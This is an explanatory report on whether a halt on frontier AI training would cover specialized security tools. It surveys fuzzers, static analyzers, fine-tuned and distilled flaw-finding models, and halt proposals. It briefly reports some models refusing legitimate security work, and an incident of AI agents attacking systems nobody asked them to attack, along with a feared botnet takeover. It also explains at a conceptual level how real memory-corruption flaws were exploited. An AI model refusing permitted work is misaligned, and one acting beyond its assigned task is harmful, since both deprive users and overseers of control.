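# Would a Halt on Frontier AI Training Reach Specialized Security Models?

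## How software flaws are found and what a training halt restricts

A halt on frontier AI training is a temporary stop to training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A company can halt its own training, a government can impose a halt, or several governments can agree to one. One reason for a halt is that the models have become dangerously good at hacking. But people also find software flaws with far cheaper tools. Some contain no AI, and others use models that their owners have trained further for security work.

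Suppose tests show that a new frontier model can break into well-defended company networks without human help, and the major governments respond by halting frontier training. Meanwhile, a firm with a dozen employees sells a service that checks customers' code for flaws. The firm has never trained a large model. It downloaded one that another company had published, and every few weeks it trains its copy further on recent flaws and their repairs. This makes the copy better at finding flaws, which is how most hacking starts. Whether the firm has to stop this training depends on how it made its tool and on which training the text of the halt forbids. Few writers discuss both security tools and halts, so most of the links between the two have to be inferred.

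### The five stages of the work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to break its security. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. For example, a function in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, copies a credential sent by another machine into a 128-byte space in memory, where a header already fills 40 bytes. The service accepts credentials of up to 400 bytes, and for 17 years the function did not check that they fit in the remaining 88. A long credential could therefore run about 300 bytes past the end and overwrite whatever came next, including the address where the program would continue. The missing check is the vulnerability, and the exploit is a series of network messages that puts chosen values into the overwritten memory and gives the attacker full control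 of the machine.

Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* uses this flaw as one of its test cases because Anthropic had presented it in April 2026 as a leading find of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Fort founded AISLE, a company whose flaw-finding system can run on many different models, so he has an interest in his main claim that the model matters less than the system around it. His division of the work into five stages is useful whether or not that claim is true.

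Finding a flaw begins with scanning, in which a person or a program picks the functions that deserve a close look. This is a large task because a codebase, meaning all of a program's source code, can run to hundreds of thousands of files. Code that handles network data before anyone has logged in is an obvious candidate. The next step is detection, which means identifying what is wrong with the right function once it has been picked. In the FreeBSD case, that means noticing that 400 is more than 88 and that no line of code guards against it.

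Triage separates real vulnerability reports from false positives, which describe vulnerabilities that do not exist, and ranks the real ones by seriousness. It is a bottleneck because false positives can far outnumber real reports. Suppose a tool examines 100,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and wrongly flags one sound function in a hundred. Its users receive about 1,000 false reports and at most ten true ones. Fort blames false reports like these for the end of the scheme under which curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid outsiders to report flaws.

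Patching means changing the code so that the flaw is gone and everything else still works. Here the patch is one comparison added before the copy. Fort lists exploit construction last and treats it as optional, though it can be far harder than the other stages. The attack code for the FreeBSD flaw came to more than 1,000 bytes and the overflow had room for about 300, so the working exploit delivered its contents over 15 separate requests. Attackers can skip patching, and defenders can often skip exploit construction because they can add a missing check without a working attack.

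### How a fuzzer works

A fuzzer is a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. It contains no description of what a flaw looks like. Before it can start, a programmer writes a harness, a short piece of code that passes raw bytes to the part of the software under test. The programmer also compiles that software with instrumentation, which means small added instructions that record which parts of the code each input sets running. The coverage-guided kind of fuzzer then repeats a loop. In AFL, a widely used example, the order is roughly this:

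1. Load a few valid inputs, such as small image files, into a queue.
2. Take the next input and trim it to the smallest version on which the software still behaves in the same way.
3. Make many altered copies of it, for example by flipping bits, inserting bytes or splicing two inputs together.
4. Run the software on each copy while the instrumentation records the path through the code.
5. Add a copy to the queue if it produced a step between parts of the code that no earlier input had produced, and save any copy that caused a crash.
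6. Return to step 2.

Most of a fuzzer's effectiveness comes from step 5. A purely random tester, as Vitiate's *Fuzzing Primer* puts it, "has no feedback about what the program is doing internally" and so seldom reaches code deep in the program. Suppose a program opens a file only if the first four bytes match a fixed signature, and checks them one at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random file passes with a chance of 1 in 256⁴, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. With feedback, a fuzzer that gets the first byte right sees the program run new code, the second comparison, so it keeps that input and alters it further. It now needs at most 256 tries for each byte, or 1,024 for all four, plus any it spends altering other parts of the file. The gain disappears if the program compares all four bytes in one operation, because a partly correct signature then leads to no new code.

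Many memory errors do not cause a crash straight away. A credential that overran the FreeBSD buffer by a few bytes might do no visible harm. Testers therefore compile in a memory checker, called a sanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it reads or writes outside its proper area of memory. libFuzzer, the LLVM compiler project's fuzzer, treats a sanitizer failure like any other crash. It stops and saves the input that caused the failure to disk, so the developer can reproduce the fault every time. A reproducible failure is strong evidence that something is wrong, but not that an attacker could use it. An ordinary fuzzer does not detect flaws that cause no memory errors, such as a web page that shows one customer another customer's records.

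Before this loop starts, a language model can write the harness, which otherwise requires a programmer who understands the code, and produce starting files with the right signature and structure. Afterwards it can read the crashes, group those with a common cause, judge which ones an attacker could use and draft a patch. The loop itself needs no model. It runs many times a second on ordinary processors, and calling a model for each input would slow it badly.

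### How a static analyzer works

A static analyzer is a program that searches source code for patterns of flaws without running the code. The crudest kind is a text search, and GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1*, a tutorial on the company's static analyzer, explains why that is not enough. Someone looking for every place where a web application takes in outside data might search for the word "request". The results will include a harmless function called `request_check` and a comment that mentions a request. Even the correct matches are of little use by themselves, because most outside data never reaches a part of the program where it could do harm.

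Better analyzers track untrusted data through a program, a technique called taint analysis. Semgrep, another analyzer, calls the place where untrusted data enters a "source" and the place where it can do damage a "sink". GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) gives the line `username = request.args.get("username")` as an example of a source. On a login page, this line would store whatever the visitor typed, and the analyzer would mark the variable `username` as tainted. If the next line joins `username` to other text to form a database command, the analyzer marks the command as tainted too. If a third line sends that command to the database, which is a sink, the analyzer reports a vulnerability called SQL injection, because a visitor could type a fragment of database code in place of a name and the database would run it. If the program had first passed `username` through a function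 that neutralizes such fragments, the analyzer would have stopped treating the data as tainted and reported nothing.

How much an analyzer catches depends on whether it tracks altered values and how much of the program it covers. After a line such as `y = x + 1`, plain data-flow analysis stops tracking the data because `y` holds a different value from `x`, but taint tracking continues because whoever controls `x` still controls `y`. An analyzer can follow data within one function or across the entire program. GitHub warns in its CodeQL documentation that program-wide analysis takes more time and computing, and advises users to narrow the search to particular sources and sinks.

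The method's weakness is that it approximates. Fort gives a small Java example from a public set of security exercises. The program makes a list of three items: the word "safe", the user's input, and the word "moresafe". It deletes the first item, which moves the input to first place and "moresafe" to second, and then puts the second item into a database command. The user's input never reaches the command. But an analyzer that treats a list as tainted once any tainted item has entered it will report SQL injection, and someone has to trace the list by hand to dismiss the report.

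Here too, a language model can be used before or after the existing analyzer. Before the analysis, it can read an unfamiliar library and propose which functions are sources, sinks or checks. There are thousands of these functions, and people write the rules for them one by one. After the analysis, it can read each reported path and discard cases like the Java list. It can also replace the analyzer and read the code directly, which lets it notice flaws for which nobody has written a rule, such as a missing permission check. However, the model may give different answers about the same code on different days, while a fixed rule always gives the same answer.

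### How developers make a model better at security work

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the very large set of numbers its behavior depends on. In pretraining, the first and general stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The later stages, called post-training, shape its skills and behavior. Many of these use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Reinforcement learning suits security work well because a crash under a memory checker automatically confirms that the model found a fault.

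Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples or tasks. It can use the same method as post-training, but the original developer usually does the post-training, while anyone with a copy of the parameters can fine-tune. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters for others to download, run and train further. The developer cannot later recall those copies. The firm in the opening case depends on this.

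In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A security company might ask a frontier model to explain 10,000 known flaws and then train a small model on the explanations. This requires access to the stronger model, or to saved copies of its answers, so restricting access can hinder distillation even if all training remains legal.

The last route involves no training. A scaffold is the software around a model that chooses which code the model reads, gives it tools and checks its answers. Anthropic's scaffold, as Fort summarizes it, opens an isolated test environment, ranks files by how exposed they are to attackers, prompts the model to look through them and test its guesses, and confirms the results with a memory checker. Better ranking or stricter checking can improve the system's output without changing the model's parameters. By inference, a halt that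 forbids only training would not restrict scaffolds, ordinary fuzzers or rule-based analyzers.

### Narrow, small and cheap to train

Specialization, size and training compute are separate properties of a model, though people who discuss specialized security models often assume that these models are small and take little compute to train. A specialized security model is one trained or further trained mainly for security work. Its size is its number of parameters, and its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it.

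A small or cheap model is not necessarily narrow, and most of the models that Fort tested are general-purpose. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, has about 20 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them at each step, so its size depends on how one counts. Fort calls it cheap because it costs 11 cents per million tokens, the word-pieces in which providers measure text. That price is for running the model, not training it.

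Other combinations are just as possible. A company could take DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and fine-tune it only on vulnerabilities. The result would be narrow and very large. The fine-tuning alone might need little computing, but the total would be enormous if it included the pretraining that DeepSeek had already done. A small model can also take a lot of computing to train, because training compute grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. A model with a tenth of the parameters and twenty times the text takes about twice the FLOP. A leading laboratory could also spend a frontier-sized amount of computing on hacking skill alone, which would make the specialized model a frontier-scale project.

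A halt must use one of these properties, or some other, to determine which models it covers. A rule based on purpose would cover different models from a rule based on FLOP, and a model's size might not matter under either rule.

### Trigger and scope

A halt's trigger is the finding that sets it off, and its scope is what it then forbids. The scope doesn't have to refer to the danger that triggered the halt. For example, governments might call a halt after a government laboratory finds that a model can break into a defended network without human help, but forbid only new training runs above N FLOP, where N is a number the drafters choose. This limit is called a compute threshold. The small firm could then keep fine-tuning its model in hacking, the skill that caused the alarm, as long as it stayed below N. A laboratory that wanted to train a huge translation model above N would have to wait.

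There may be a practical reason for that mismatch. Testers can measure hacking skill only once a model exists, but a rule about training has to apply before then. The developer and the regulator can both estimate FLOP in advance from the number of chips and the planned weeks of training. A ban defined by purpose, such as one on all training that improves the ability to find or exploit vulnerabilities, would cover the small firm. But to enforce it, an inspector would have to know what was in the training examples, and the same example of a flaw can teach a model to repair it or to attack it.

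The restraints that companies have adopted or proposed in 2026 vary in the same way. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The delay covered one stage of training for one model, and the company named no particular incident as the trigger. OpenAI's pause in August did follow from concern over hacking, and it held back the largest planned run while smaller training continued (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points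 out that this measure does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. A developer could therefore post-train a model heavily on hacking without changing its pretraining loss, so a limit on loss alone would miss most specialized security training.

As of December 2026, no international halt on frontier training is in force. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on September 25 and reached no binding agreement on AI, promising only to keep talking. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers a later agreement, made in Shenzhen, which does not restrict training. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House on September 29 is voluntary, and *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new public campaign,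 Team Human, that is still demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). On December 6 he made an exception for a verifiable global pause that included China, but put its chances at "very low", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He thinks a slowdown is more realistic, with strong regulation in democracies, and with export controls on chips and crackdowns on distillation to hold China back.

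## Three views on whether specialized tools escape a halt

No halt is in force, so there is no text to settle how one would affect specialized security tools. Published work supports three positions. The first is that a halt would not cover these tools and they already do most of the security work, so a halt would change little in computer security. The second is that a halt would not cover them, but they cannot replace new frontier models. The third is that coverage depends on how the drafters write the halt.

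Hardly anyone holds any of these three positions in full, because so few people write about both specialized tools and halts. Most of the premises come from existing writing, but the steps that connect the two subjects are inferences.

### The tools escape and do most of the job

The main source for this position is Fort, who sums up his case as "the moat is the system, not the model". A moat here is a lasting advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. He was answering Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, and his article is about tools only. Carried over to a halt, his reasoning goes like this:

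1. Security work is a chain of different tasks, and a model's intelligence is one input among several. The others are the model's price, its speed and the expertise that people have put into the scaffold.
2. Once a scaffold has narrowed the search to the right code, cheap models that anyone can download can do much of the detection.
3. A defender can afford to run a cheap model over an entire codebase, and this coverage makes up for weaker judgment.
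4. Defenders need to find, sort and repair flaws much more often than they need finished exploits.
5. A halt on frontier training would leave scaffolds, existing models and cheap further training alone.
6. The halt would therefore cost defenders little. It would also restrain attackers little, because they can get the same tools.

Fort argues for steps 1 to 4. Steps 5 and 6 are inferences, and he asserts neither.

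A made-up example shows why step 3 is plausible. A company has $1,000 to check 10,000 functions for flaws. An expensive model costs $1 per function and recognizes a flaw nine times in ten, while a cheap one costs 2 cents and recognizes it four times in ten. The company can check only 1,000 functions with the expensive model, so if nobody knows where to look, it finds about 9% of the flaws. With the cheap model, it can check every function five times, and if each pass is an independent try, it finds about 92%.

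The result is fragile, though. A scaffold that ranks the code well might put 90% of the flaws among the 1,000 functions that the expensive model reads, which would raise the share of flaws it finds to 81%. The five passes may also not be independent, because a model that cannot follow the arithmetic behind a subtle flaw will probably miss it every time. Each extra pass also produces more false positives to sort through.

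AISLE's record in real software is better support. Fort reports that since mid-2025 the company has found more than 180 vulnerabilities that outsiders confirmed, in over 30 projects, including all 12 flaws in a single security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. But AISLE used a range of models, and Fort says only that Anthropic's did not consistently do better than the others. This is good evidence that defenders do not depend on one company's model, but weaker evidence that cheap models are enough, since some of the models may have been other companies' frontier models.

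The security writer Bruce Schneier leans the same way. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) pointed readers to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model and said the model needs more scaffolding but is "just as good". This is a one-line judgment of someone else's analysis, and it too concerns tools rather than halts.

The argument is weakest on attackers. In AISLE's own tests, small open-weight models analyzed much of what Anthropic had showcased, but Fort had given them the vulnerable function, often with hints. He calls the results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search. He also grants that building exploits may depend more on frontier models, but replies that defenders seldom need to build them. Because attackers usually do, Fort's premises allow a conclusion other than step 6, namely that a halt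 would do defenders little harm and still hold back some attackers. How much it held them back would depend on what they can already do with existing models, which a training halt does not remove.

### The tools escape but cannot replace frontier models

Anthropic's and OpenAI's security teams have published the evidence for this position, again while writing about tools. The argument runs:

1. In the same scaffold, a stronger model produces far more working exploits than a weaker one.
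2. Anthropic got this gain without training the model for hacking. It came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided.
3. Frontier models find flaws that fuzzers and human reviewers missed for years, and they make fuzzers quicker to set up.
4. Some of the best specialized models are themselves versions of frontier models.
5. A frontier halt would therefore cut off the main supply of new security skill, even though cheap tools stayed legal.
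6. The halt would cost defenders much, and it would keep the most capable attacks from improving.

Steps 1 to 4 rest on what the two companies report. Steps 5 and 6 are inferences.

The best evidence for step 1 is *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had earlier asked its model Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in the browser Firefox, all of which the next version of Firefox had fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. In a broader test on about 1,000 open-source projects, Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets.

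To search for unknown flaws, the team kept the simple scaffold from its earlier work, in which the main prompt essentially asks the model to find a vulnerability in the program. If most of the value lay in the scaffold, changing only the model should not matter so much. Fort could reply that the largest jump is in exploit construction, the one stage he treats as optional.

The evidence for step 3 includes a flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that testers have fuzzed heavily. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mark places with no slice. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets the marker's number, so the program treats empty space as part of the picture and writes outside its proper memory. Carlini and colleagues say that every fuzzer and reviewer had missed this since 2010. A likely reason is that ordinary videos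 have only a handful of slices per frame, and a fuzzer that adds more reaches little new code to guide it until it gets to 65,536. A model that reads the code can detect the clash directly. However, the same team judged the flaw hard to exploit, so it is stronger evidence of better detection than of greater danger.

Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* offers smaller evidence against the view that the scaffold matters most. Heelan found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel using OpenAI's model o3, with no scaffold or tools. But he had been auditing that part of the kernel himself and had already found other bugs in it, so an expert had narrowed the search, a task Fort assigns to the system.

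OpenAI draws the practical conclusion most firmly in *Daybreak* (2026), an announcement of its tools for defenders, which says that defenders "absolutely need access" to the ability of frontier models to find and check flaws. According to The Hacker News (2026), the program's findings include 24 exploits that give a local user higher privileges in Linux. Frontier models also improve the tools that would escape a halt. OpenAI reports that engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used its model GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a complete fuzzing lab in less than a day, which they estimated would ordinarily take at least several weeks.

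This evidence is hard to apply to a halt for two reasons. First, it all comes from existing models, which defenders could keep using. A halt would prevent the next jump in capability, and nobody can measure the size of that jump in advance, though the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview suggests it could be large. Second, OpenAI itself says the bottleneck has moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. If maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle, a model that finds still more is less useful to them unless it also writes and tests patches they can trust.

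Carlini and colleagues expect language models to become a standard defensive tool in the long run, as fuzzers did despite early fears that they would help attackers. They allow that attackers could gain more in the short run if laboratories release models carelessly, so they propose giving defenders access first. By inference, a halt during the dangerous early period could protect defenders, while a long halt could delay the advantage that the team expects them to gain. Both companies sell frontier models, and so have an interest in showing that defenders need them, just as Fort has an interest in the scaffold.

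Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds the public position on halts most closely linked to this evidence. He expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others misuse or build carelessly. But in opposing a stop, he points to authoritarian states, AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build AI safely, and does not cite security tools that might escape the stop.

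### Escape depends on how the halt is written

The first two arguments share a premise, that the tools would escape. People who write about halts and slowdowns give reason to doubt that it holds in general. They say little about specialized security models, so their part of the argument is about rules:

1. A halt forbids what its text forbids, whatever danger led to it.
2. Drafters have different aims. Some want to prevent a superintelligent system, and others want leading companies to slow down while safety work catches up.
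3. Rules that serve these aims draw their lines in different places: by the computing used, by the kind of research or by the company that does the training.
4. The same specialized security model can be legal under one of these rules and illegal under another.
5. So nobody can say in general whether specialized tools escape. It depends on choices that drafters have yet to make.

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until they can be confident of its safety. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, far below today's frontier, and restrict some research. MIRI says this would effectively end all work advancing the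 frontier of general AI abilities, possibly for decades. But the treaty would preserve access to current AI applications, and MIRI wants exceptions for safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars.

A model that only looks for software flaws is clearly application-specific. It is harder to say whether it is safe, because a list of unpatched flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and MIRI's summary does not settle the point. A regulator could allow models to find flaws but not to write exploits, though training a model to find flaws probably also helps it write exploits. The research rules are a separate problem. MIRI hopes they will affect only the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills. By inference, an engineer who invents a better training method at a security firm could be one of them, even if the firm trains only small models.

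Amodei's proposals to "pace the frontier" apply to companies that build frontier models, although fear of hacking was one of his two main reasons for them. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He described an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The legal framework he added in November would bind only companies at or near the frontier, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic's new waiting period similarly starts when the company finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals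 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

A halt that applies only to certain companies can treat similar specialized models differently. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a temporary pause among its options. One way to enforce it would be to make frontier companies spend all their computing on serving outside customers. OpenAI presumably could not then train a successor to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its security version of GPT-5.5, but a small firm fine-tuning a downloaded model could continue, even if the result had similar skills. Defenders would lose new specialized models from the best-equipped developers but keep full access to existing frontier models, because the companies would have to keep serving customers.

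Someone who thinks the tools escape could object that the choice of text matters less than this suggests. No published proposal covers fuzzers or static analyzers, and copies of open-weight models are already on private machines. A treaty can also forbid things that inspectors cannot see. Because of this problem, MIRI proposes limiting how many AI chips anyone may keep at an unmonitored site. The objection is strong for existing models, but for future specialized models it holds only if developers can train them with little computing power, outside the large data centers that inspectors would watch.

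### The four questions that divide them

These arguments differ partly on values, such as how much risk to accept from superhuman AI, but mostly on four factual questions.

The open question is how well cheap tools perform on a whole program when nobody has pointed to the flaw. Fort mostly tested detection after the search had narrowed, and Carlini and colleagues found the largest differences in exploits, so both could be right. Good detection is weak evidence of how a tool performs across the whole process. Suppose a cheap system picks out the right function half the time, recognizes the flaw in 80% of those cases and keeps 90% of its true reports through triage. It then delivers 36% of the flaws, but a test of detection alone would show only the 80%. A fair comparison would give cheap and frontier models equally good scaffolds, the same unfamiliar codebase and the same budget, then count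 confirmed flaws and false positives. It would count exploits separately, because attackers need them more than defenders do. If cheap systems came close to frontier models at finding flaws but not at writing exploits, a halt would hurt defenders less than it would hurt the most ambitious attackers.

Whether a compute threshold can cover specialized training depends on how much compute that training takes. If training a good security model takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a frontier run, any threshold low enough to catch it would also catch a great deal of ordinary business training. If it takes a much larger share, or if regulators count the pretraining of the underlying model, even a firm that only fine-tunes might exceed the limit. Published figures often don't measure training compute. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of a thousand searches through OpenBSD, an operating system,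 at under $20,000, but that is the cost of running a finished model. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber gives test scores but no training cost.

Readers can learn much of what the rules cover from the proposals themselves. They need to know whether a rule binds everyone or only leading companies, whether it exempts narrow or defensive models, and whether it restricts the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. The last of these matters most for defenders in the short run. MIRI's treaty and AI Futures Project's pause would both leave current AI in use, which limits the immediate loss on any of the three views. A halt that also withdrew existing models would cause a much greater loss.

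Whether specialized models would keep improving without new frontier models is the hardest of the four questions to answer, and the evidence is mixed. If hacking skill comes mainly from general improvements, as it did for Mythos Preview, progress in specialized models would slow soon after frontier training stopped. But on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. The security vendor Penligent relays OpenAI's scores for two later general models, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. On this test, specializing GPT-5.5 raised its score more than the move to GPT-5.6 Sol did, and nearly as much as the move to Astra. The test conditions may have differed, and part of the gain may reflect fewer refusals, since OpenAI designed the Cyber version to be more permissive. On two tests closer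 to finding and reproducing flaws, GPT-5.5-Cyber beat GPT-5.5 by only 3.8 and 6.7 percentage points.

Much also depends on which countries stop. Small developers often start from other people's open-weight models or train on the answers of stronger ones, and a frontier halt would stop both sources from improving. AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress similarly comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It estimates that if only the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up. This suggests that during that year, security firms everywhere could switch to each new Chinese open-weight model as it appeared. If China halted too, they would be limited to the models already published, and further gains would have to come from better training examples, better scaffolds and more fine-tuning.

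## How well fuzzers, static analyzers and small specialized models find flaws

How much defenders would lose from a halt on frontier training depends partly on the current abilities of tools the halt wouldn't cover. Of these tools, fuzzers have the longest record.

### Tools that need no new training

Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source software, since 2016. The service runs fuzzers around the clock on Google's computers and reports crashes to each project's developers. Google says that by May 2025 it had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in about 1,000 projects.

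Even so, fuzzers can miss a flaw for decades. In November 2024, Google announced that OSS-Fuzz had found 26 new vulnerabilities using harnesses that a language model had written or improved. One had probably been in OpenSSL for about twenty years. OSS-Fuzz had tested OpenSSL for much of that time, but no human-written harness could reach the faulty code. Better harnesses would probably not have exposed the FFmpeg flaw, which gave fuzzers no feedback to follow, and they do not help with missing permission checks. A training halt would presumably not stop developers from adding better harnesses, since models that can write them already exist.

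The AI Cyber Challenge tested how well fuzzers find flaws when combined with other tools. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs totaling about 54 million lines of code, and a system had to find a flaw, supply an input that triggered it and write a patch. By DARPA's count, the seven systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

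The finalists combined fuzzers and program analysis with general language models, mostly commercial ones. The winner, Team Atlanta, also fine-tuned a small version of Meta's open-weight model Llama to help with patching, but this was one part of a large system. The contest is therefore good evidence for scaffolds but weak evidence for specialized models. It also suited fuzzers, because the organizers wanted an input that set off a sanitizer as proof of a flaw, which rules out many flaws in a program's logic. The figure of 54 is the combined total for seven systems, so each found fewer.

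Static analyzers did much worse on some of the same material. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) ran several existing tools and a model of their own on five projects that DARPA had prepared for the challenge: the web server Nginx, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, the image library libexif and two Java projects, Tika and ZooKeeper. The projects contained 25 known flaws. GitHub's CodeQL found two, both in Tika. RepoAudit, which uses a language model to help follow tainted data, found one, in Nginx. It follows data through at most four functions, and some flaws depend on longer chains.

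The fuzzers in this test raised no false alarms but found few of the flaws. However, the team gave each harness only one processor core for 24 hours. That fairly represents a quick check before a release, but not OSS-Fuzz, which keeps running for years.

### Judging one function at a time

Most research on small specialized models uses an easier task than searching a whole project. Researchers show the model one piece of code and ask whether it contains a vulnerability. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines the basic problem as labeling a code snippet 1 or 0.

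Nie and colleagues, who work at four American universities, built one of the most fully documented models of this kind. VulnLLM-R has seven billion parameters, and the team made it by distillation in five steps:

1. They collected about 13,000 code samples in Python, C and C++, half of them vulnerable. The safe half included patched versions of the vulnerable code as well as ordinary functions.
2. They asked two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to analyze each sample eight times. They kept the shortest analysis that reached the right answer.
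3. Where all eight attempts failed, they wrote hints for that type of flaw, such as a reminder to check both ends of an array's range, and asked again. This gave them about 30% more usable examples. They then removed the hints, so that the small model would learn to manage without them.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general open-weight model, on the analyses, and then on shortened versions of them.
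5. They fine-tuned it again on records of OpenAI's model o3 working inside a scaffold, where it could look up other functions by name. Again they kept only the records that ended in a correct verdict.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which made the model worse. The scoring gave the most credit for naming the right type of flaw, a little less for noticing that some flaw was there, and a penalty for wrong answers. When every attempt at a hard example failed, the method gave neither reward nor penalty. The team thinks this taught the model that calling code safe was the easiest option, and the model began to miss many more flaws.

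Researchers usually score a detector by its F1, which combines precision, the share of its reports that are correct, and recall, the share of real flaws that it reports. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. VulnLLM-R had an F1 of 0.723 on Python and 0.870 on Java. It scored 0.737 on C in one of the team's comparisons but 0.601 on C and C++ together in another, so its performance in those languages is uncertain. Nie and colleagues report that it beat both of its teacher models, as well as o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with short answers that averaged 362 tokens.

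The Java score looks the most impressive because the training data contained no Java, but some of the apparent transfer between languages may come from design features that the Java test programs share with some of the training programs. All the Java test samples came from Juliet, a collection of small artificial programs from a US standards agency, and the team had trained the model on Juliet's C and C++ programs.

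In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) compared newer general models with Defense-LLM, a specialized model made by their employer, SuperIntel. They tested the models on 150 functions from the same public test set. SuperIntel built Defense-LLM from an open-weight model with 80 billion parameters. It generated tens of thousands of training examples from known vulnerabilities and from web applications it had built for the purpose. Defensive examples explained the cause of a flaw, supplied a patch and described how to spot attacks in server logs. The company trained the model three times on all the examples, then twice more on those an AI reviewer had rated most effective.

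A vulnerable function counted as found only if the model also named the right type of flaw. The last column is the correct detection rate on vulnerable functions minus the false alarm rate on safe ones, so a model that flagged functions at random would score about zero.

| Model | Flaws found (of 78) | False alarms (of 72 safe functions) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 | 75 |
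| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 (without reasoning) | 58 | 24 | 41 |

The specialized model found fewer flaws than four of the six general models, but it raised far fewer false alarms. SuperIntel reduced false alarms by training it to call a function safe whenever it was unsure. Extra caution alone would have lowered both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but the last column suggests that the model also separated flawed functions from safe ones better. Its lead over Codex 5.3 is two flaws and four false alarms, which could easily be luck in a test of this size. It took 2.3 seconds per function on one GPU, against 58 seconds for Opus 4.7 through Anthropic's servers.

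The strongest general models are missing from the table. Dahiya and colleagues tried to include Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos, but could not complete the runs because their requests were repeatedly refused on security grounds. Refusals are also a practical reason to specialize, since GPT-5.4 declined legitimate security work in two or three runs out of five.

A detector that people could run by itself over a large codebase would need a false alarm rate many times lower than any in the table. About half of the functions in the test were vulnerable, while in real software only a tiny fraction are. In the earlier example of 100,000 functions with ten serious flaws, Defense-LLM's rate of 9.7% would produce about 9,700 false reports along with eight or nine true ones. Opus 4.7 would produce about 36,000 false reports. The real numbers might be lower, since many of the safe functions in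 the test were repaired versions of vulnerable ones and therefore unusually easy to mistake for them.

### Surface patterns and real understanding

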